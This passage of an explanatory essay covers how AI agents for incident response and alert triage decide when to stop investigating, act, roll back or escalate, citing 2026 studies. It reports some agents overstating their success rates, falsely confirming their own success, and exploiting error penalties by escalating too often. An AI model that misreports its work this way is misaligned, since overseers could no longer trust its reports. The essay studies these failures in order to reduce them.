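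Such a reward may still not make the agent investigate. In the two-cause example, the query would raise the expected score from 0.79 to 0.88, and that gain of 0.09 is less than the 0.15 deducted for running it. An agent trained on this reward alone would learn to state its uncertainty accurately and stop. The reward also needs to include a penalty for acting on a wrong answer.

Agents could estimate their chances of success much more accurately. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at only 22% of tasks. Prompting the agents to look for bugs in their work gave the best calibration, but this involved no change in training. Liu and colleagues trained some of their medical models to state a confidence that matched Llama's success rate. This slightly helped the models that lacked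 part of CaRT's training but made no significant difference to those trained with the full method.

An agent is most likely to exploit a large penalty for errors by escalating too often. With k = 15, the agent in the example does best to escalate immediately. If each escalation carried a penalty of 0.1 to reflect an analyst's time, querying would again be better, scoring −0.07 compared with −0.10 for escalating immediately. The trainer also has to include enough cases the agent can solve by searching, because an agent trained mostly on unsolvable cases may learn that searching is pointless.

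Current agents differ widely in how readily they act. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) gave agents 117 changes or requests from software projects and asked them to update the documentation only where necessary. GPT-5.5 made a change in 96.3% of the cases that needed one but correctly did nothing in only 28.6% of the others. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 were 79.3% and 85.7%. Doing nothing here is closer to dismissing an alert than to escalating it, but someone training a triage agent would face the same trade-off between missed and unnecessary actions. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the quality of the updates and the rate of correct inaction, so an agent that always acts or never acts scores zero.

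Other 2026 projects train agents directly to make these choices. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* cites Zhang, Dong and colleagues on the boundary between searching and answering, and Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to teach agents when to retry a failed tool, switch to another or abstain.

### From training tasks to live incidents

None of these experiments shows that better decisions about when to stop investigating carry over to live incident work. CaRT used simulated patients and mathematics problems, and SeekBench used factual questions. DataTrace is the closest to incident response, but its training gains come from faults that researchers injected into test systems. Kwok and colleagues proposed training models on injected faults and testing them on problems that real database users had reported, but did not run that experiment.

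They did compare untrained models on the two kinds of problem. GPT-5.6 Sol found the cause of 68.8% of the injected faults and 38 of 39 reported problems, while DeepSeek V4 Flash found 41.4% of the injected faults but only 2 of 40 reported problems. The reported problems required different skills because most were queries that ran without errors but answered the wrong question. A model that learns when to stop from injected faults may therefore learn a rule that doesn't suit the incidents it handles once deployed.

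Training on a company's own incidents would avoid some of this mismatch, but the company's records may list a missed attack as benign. An agent trained on those records would then earn the full reward for dismissing the attack. Reinvestigated alerts would be safer to train on, but few of them would be attacks.

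## Acting before the cause is known

If an agent hasn't learned when to stop searching, the software that runs it can make it stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, a study from October 2026, tested this on agents whose search tool failed. The agents had up to eight actions to answer a factual question that required two pieces of evidence. The study replaced some search results with paragraphs about unrelated subjects. In some runs the tool failed throughout, and in others it recovered after one to three failures or broke down partway. Agents that always quit at once or never quit would therefore do badly in some runs.

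When the researchers asked the agents about a broken tool's results in a separate copy of the conversation, the agents called them useless 97–100% of the time. But after five such results in a row, five of the seven models answered on at most 7% of questions, and they usually kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the software forced it to answer there from memory, it got 114 right.

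The agents' basic instructions didn't mention a limit on actions or any penalty for not answering, so continuing wasn't obviously foolish. The researchers therefore tried giving the agents more information. The table shows the results for two small models, with success rates averaged over the different patterns of tool failure.

| What changed | When the models stopped | Success, Llama 3.1 8B | Success, Qwen3 8B |
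|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Usually at the limit | 26.3% | 44.8% |
| Permission to answer from memory | Llama as before; Qwen3 earlier, whatever the results | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Permission, plus a stated limit and a counter | Mostly at the last action | 31.2% | 46.4% |
| The same, plus a price for each search | Mostly at the last action | 31.7% | 45.8% |
| Permission, plus a written rule to answer after five useless results | Llama partly followed the rule; Qwen3 answered early | 26.7% | 43.9% |
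| Software that enforces the five-result rule | After five useless results | 32.8% | 47.4% |

Stating the limit raised success almost as much as enforcing the rule. But when the limit was doubled, the small models waited until the sixteenth action to answer instead of the eighth, while under the enforced rule they answered at the same point as before. The models that waited made about twice as many searches with a broken tool and were no more successful. In an incident, those extra searches would delay the response.

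Part of the gain may have come just from making the agents answer. A version that labeled results useless at random, but equally often, did only one to three percentage points worse than the enforced rule. The rule also helped some stronger models, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's average success from 50% to 60%. Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence, and it still ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it. The rule raised Sonnet's success from 40% to 51% when the tool failed throughout, but the average gain across all the patterns was not significant.

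A triage agent needs a different version of this rule. A model may remember a fact about a band, but it can't remember which addresses an insurance company's backup account used last month. If the software forced the agent to give a verdict after five empty searches, the agent might well dismiss the alert, as the agents in ALERT-BENCH tended to do. The software should instead make the agent try a different log or escalate. Small models may not do this unprompted. Given a working backup tool, Llama had switched to it by the fourth action on only 17% of questions.

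The number five also suits this experiment, in which broken tools recovered after at most three failures. If a log takes longer to catch up, the same rule could stop an agent just before the evidence arrives.

### Outage agents that quit or loop

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in 310 agent runs on ITBench, a benchmark of computer outages and other IT work. They labeled each run using MAST, a list of 14 ways agents fail. Gemini 3 Flash found 75.5% of the true causes on average, Kimi-K2 found 28.6% and GPT-OSS 120B found 12.4%.

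Kimi-K2's failed runs showed a 46% increase in premature termination and a 43% increase in failures to recognize when the task should end. It often quit just before solving the problem or got stuck in loops. Telling it to search for longer might help with premature termination but would make the failures to stop worse. In 92% of its failed runs, Kimi-K2 also acted inconsistently with its own reasoning, such as by identifying the right next step and then running a redundant command.

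An agent that repeats a step may still be making progress. More than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, and Gemini repeated steps less in failed runs than in successful runs. An engineer may check the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. Sebin and colleagues recommend software that detects loops, but the software would have to check whether repeated queries were still returning new information.

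Their classification of failures gives little guidance on whether to end a run when an agent wrongly confirms its own success. They call this mistake, incorrect verification, the strongest predictor of failure and the most prominent "fatal" flaw. It was 52% more common in Gemini's failed runs. But they also list it among the recoverable flaws, because it appears in successful runs too. Both descriptions can be true, since the mistake often does harm but not always. Difficult incidents may also cause both the flaw and the failure, just as they may explain the link Riddell and colleagues found between stalling and wrong diagnoses.

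To prevent false claims of success, Sebin and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish only when a tool confirms the result, for instance by showing that the alert has cleared. This is a sensible check on whether the service has recovered, but an alert can clear while its cause remains.

### Limiting the harm first

Experienced engineers treat recovery and diagnosis as separate jobs. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a guide for the engineers who keep its services running, tells them to get the system working as well as it can in a major outage before they look for the root cause, even though their first instinct is to look for the cause. For example, they might send traffic to a healthy group of servers or switch off part of the service. The guide compares this to teaching new pilots to fly the airplane before they troubleshoot. If a fault is corrupting data, stopping the whole system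 may be better than letting it run.

This lets an agent recommend a mitigation while its diagnosis is still "unknown", instead of choosing between an early diagnosis and a long search. Google also divides the work among people during large incidents. According to Crume, Cepoi and colleagues in *Incident Management Guide*, an incident commander coordinates the response and a communications lead keeps everyone informed, so an operations lead is free to work on mitigation.

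In *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, Allspaw (2015) studied how engineers behaved during a real outage at Etsy, an online marketplace, in the 2014 holiday shopping season. He reconstructed the outage from chat transcripts, records of the graphs people had opened, and interviews. *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), a summary of his thesis, gives the sequence of events.

At 1:06 p.m., reports arrived that the homepage was showing generic items instead of personalized ones. By 1:18 the team had noticed that a request for the page's sidebar was very slow, and a minute later they were discussing whether to turn it off. They suspected a module that featured particular shops until 1:36, when they began to suspect one that linked to Etsy's blog instead. A blog post pointed to a shop that had closed, so the request for the shop's data returned an error. The team took down the post and, between 2:00 and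 2:15, restored the sidebar without the blog module.

The engineers left that module off overnight because they still had to fix the code. They had restored the service before fixing the weakness that let one closed shop slow down the homepage. The system didn't store these errors for reuse, so every page view triggered another slow request. The engineers considered five hypotheses, and nearly all their actions were meant to reduce the harm and stabilize the site.

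The team's first rule of thumb was to look for a recent software change. This is often a good place to start, but no release had caused this outage, so undoing one would not have ended it. If no recent change fit, the engineers widened the search and tended to pursue whatever explanation came to mind most easily, often because it resembled a recent or memorable incident. That can save time or lead to anchoring. Allspaw studied only one outage, so the study doesn't show how often either happens.

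### When to undo a release

Suppose the insurance company's website fails shortly after a software release, and the evidence so far gives a 60% probability that the release caused the failure. Undoing the release (a rollback) takes 5 minutes. A full diagnosis takes 20 minutes, and the right fix then takes another 5. The table shows how long the outage lasts under three plans.

| Plan | Release is the cause (60%) | Something else is the cause (40%) | Average |
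|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose, then fix | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Roll back, then diagnose if that fails | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Do both at once | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 13 minutes |

Rolling back first saves 10 minutes on average, although it wastes 5 minutes in four cases out of ten. If p is the probability that the release is to blame, the average outage is 5p + 30(1 − p) minutes with an immediate rollback and 25 minutes with diagnosis first. Rolling back is therefore faster when p is above 20%. More generally:

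roll back first if p > rollback time / (diagnosis time + repair time)

An agent can recommend rolling back a release even when it thinks the release is unlikely to be the cause. People may resist such advice because of omission bias, which Awanzo and Thompson describe as judging harm from one's own actions more severely than the same harm from doing nothing. If a rollback is justified once the release has a 20% chance of being the cause, an engineer who holds off until the chance exceeds 50% will wait too long whenever it is between 20% and 50%.

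Even if a check before the rollback showed with certainty whether the release was to blame, it would only avoid the useless rollbacks, which take up 0.4 × 5 = 2 minutes on average. A check that took 3 minutes would therefore prolong the outage on average.

The calculation assumes that a rollback does no harm of its own. Suppose instead that it would lose the insurance claims customers had filed since the release, which the company considers as bad as 10 more minutes of outage. Rolling back first is then as bad on average as diagnosing first. Doing both at once is still slightly better, at 23 minutes, but only if there are enough people or agents for both jobs and the rollback doesn't interfere with the diagnosis.

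### What a quick fix can destroy or hide

A rollback may destroy evidence needed for the diagnosis. Restarting a program clears its memory, which may hold the only record of what went wrong. Google's troubleshooting guide therefore advises engineers to preserve logs and similar evidence even when hurrying to restore a service. They can also take one faulty server out of use and leave it running for later study.

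During an attack, the intruder may also be watching how defenders respond. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in four other countries, warns against several hasty responses. If defenders clean a machine before copying its memory, they can lose evidence of what the intruder did. If they block the address the intruder uses, the intruder can switch to an unmonitored one. Resetting one password may achieve little because the intruder probably has others. Any of these actions may alert the intruder, who may then hide or do more damage.

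Waiting is dangerous too. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, says responders must balance quick recovery against observing the attacker. If they delay containment to collect evidence, the attacker could gain more access or break into other systems.

The two pieces of advice fit different moments in an attack. Watching makes more sense while an intruder is exploring the network slowly and the defenders don't know which accounts are affected. When customer records are leaving the insurance company, continuing to watch adds to the harm. A reasonable compromise would be to save the server's memory and a list of its connections, if that takes only seconds, and then cut the server off from the outside. The team could reset the passwords all at the same time once it knew about the intruder's second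 account.

Recovery after a mitigation is also weak proof of the cause. Suppose a rollback ends 95% of outages that the release caused and 20% of the others, perhaps because it restarts a stuck program. If the service recovers, the odds that the release caused the outage rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.95/0.20 = 7.1, or from a probability of 60% to about 88%. The chance that the fault remains and could cause another outage is still roughly one in eight.

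*TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Microsoft's Azure cloud in which a user's AI training job failed with what looked like a graphics-chip error. Restarting the machine cleared the error, but it came back when training resumed. The cause was a mismatch between two driver versions, and the hardware was fine. An agent that took the recovery as proof of a temporary hardware fault would have closed the incident with the wrong explanation.

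Proving a cause usually requires reproducing the failure at will, which Google notes can be hard in a live system. Until someone does, the agent should record the case as "service restored, cause unconfirmed" and leave it open.

### Choosing between action and another query

The choice depends mainly on how much harm the incident does each minute, how easily someone could undo the proposed action, and whether the next query could change the decision. An agent could consider these in the following order.

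1. **Estimate the harm per minute.** Include harm that is about to start, such as a disk that will be full in ten minutes.
2. **List the available mitigations and what each would destroy.** An action that someone can reverse in a minute may still erase memory or alert an intruder.
3. **Name the next query and the result that would change the decision.** If no result would change it, the query can wait until after the action.
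4. **Compare the harm during the query with the harm it could prevent.** If acting now is better and the action is easy to undo, save the evidence that would otherwise disappear and act. If the action is hard to undo, ask someone with the authority to decide, and suggest a smaller reversible step for the meantime.
5. **Continue the diagnosis after the action.** Give the mitigation an expiry date, so that an emergency measure doesn't become permanent by accident.

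In the suspicious transfer at the insurance company, suppose the probability of theft is only 5%. Each minute of copying would do 50 points of damage, while interrupting a genuine backup would do 2 points because someone would have to run it again. Searching for one minute before acting has an expected damage of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points. Cutting the connection immediately has an expected damage of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 points. The agent should therefore cut the connection and then search, even though it is 95% sure that the transfer is harmless. If each minute of copying did only 5 points of damage, the expected damage from searching first would be 0.25 points, and the agent should search first.

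Letting an agent do whatever it calculates to be best is still risky, because its probabilities may be wrong and an attacker could deliberately provoke shutdowns. NIST suggests automating some containment, such as isolating an infected laptop, while also letting people choose actions manually. It adds that people may make these choices more easily and quickly if the organization has set criteria in advance. A company could let an agent take a short list of reversible actions on its own and require it to ask before doing anything else.

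TSGuard is more cautious still and only diagnoses failures, because its designers consider unsupervised mitigation by language models too risky. Its main contribution here is faster diagnosis. When an AI job fails, TSGuard looks up similar past incidents and runs the tests for up to two likely causes. If that doesn't find the cause, it works through a tree of known causes, starting with the most likely branches and backing out of those the tests rule out. If this also fails, it suggests other causes from the evidence it already has. It sends cases it can't resolve to the cloud provider's engineers, with a report of everything it tried.

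Yang, Deng and colleagues tested TSGuard on 208 past incidents from Azure. Testing took an average of 304 seconds, compared with 830 seconds for an approach that ran every available test. TSGuard's diagnoses were also more accurate, with an F1 score of 0.85 against 0.62. The model that received all the test results often focused on small, meaningless variations and missed the important measurements. Running the most informative tests first can therefore be both faster and more accurate than running them all.

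If the 20-minute diagnosis took 63% less time, as in TSGuard's tests, diagnosis and repair together would take about 12 minutes, and the threshold for rolling back first would rise from 20% to 41%.

TSGuard's speed depends on incidents resembling earlier ones. It resolved about half of the incidents using only the records of similar cases. When the researchers removed one complicated kind of fault from its tree of causes, its accuracy on those incidents fell from 42.5% to zero. The incidents it couldn't resolve had taken engineers a median of 123 hours, compared with 53 hours for all incidents. An agent that works this way needs a time limit after which it hands the case over, or it may keep ruling out known causes when the problem is new.

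### Handing the case to a person

An escalation should let the analyst continue the investigation without repeating the agent's work or simply accepting its view. NIST recommends recording a summary of each incident, signs of compromise, the status of every assigned action and the next steps. Google's troubleshooting guide also recommends recording the ideas people had, the tests they ran and the results. For the suspicious transfer, an escalation could look like this.

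| Part of the escalation | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | The backup account began sending data to an outside address at 02:10. That night's backup had finished at 01:35. |
| Harm so far | Three minutes of data left the company, possibly including customer records. |
| Actions taken | The agent saved the server's memory and cut its outside connection at 02:13. One command restores the connection. |
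| Explanations still open | Theft with a stolen password, a second backup job, or a move to a new storage provider. |
| Searches that failed | The search of the account's past addresses timed out twice, so nobody knows whether this address is new. |
| Most useful next step | Ask the storage team whether it recognizes the address. |
| Decision needed | Restore the connection or lock the account before the next backup at 01:00. |

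The row for failed searches is especially important because without it, the analyst might assume that the agent had checked the past addresses and found nothing unusual. Wording also matters, since a title such as "Probable backup, please confirm" would suggest an answer before the analyst saw any evidence. Awanzo and Thompson note that the way a medical team hands over a patient can influence how the next team judges the case. In one study they reviewed, this influence was evident in 5 of 10 interviews with emergency doctors.

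Experiments with doctors show that a wrong verdict from a computer can strongly affect the person checking it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

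| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If analysts reacted the same way, human review would catch only between a fifth and a half of an agent's wrong verdicts. But these percentages may not apply to analysts. The gap includes any help the radiologists got from correct suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. The researchers also made up the suggestions, so the study measures people's response to supposed AI advice rather than to a real product.

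*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that compared AI advice with a baseline. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (probably an odds ratio), while wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. An agent can therefore improve its analysts' average performance and still make them worse at catching its mistakes.

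*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary medical practice that found no sign of doctors copying the AI. A chatbot assessed patients before they saw a specialist, and a classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had received its assessments from those of doctors who hadn't. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong. If its assessments usually matched what the doctors would have concluded anyway, the notes would have looked alike whether or not the doctors copied them.

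Comparable figures for security analysts are hard to find. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how displaying an AI's confidence affects decisions to escalate. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security staff ranked overreliance on language models as a greater concern than the models' tendency to make things up, and most wanted to keep a person involved in decisions. Many were willing to adopt the models anyway because of competitive pressure. The study proposes an experiment in which junior and senior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's help.

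Until someone runs such an experiment, the best guide is research on people using other automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes evidence that people rely less on an AI's recommendation when they must make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, but they reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem from scratch. A link that reruns the decisive search may therefore protect an analyst from overreliance better than a fluent paragraph explaining why the transfer is probably a backup.

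Limiting the harm first also gives the analyst time to form an independent judgment. Once the outside connection is cut, the analyst can spend a few minutes reading the evidence and writing down a first opinion before opening the agent's verdict.
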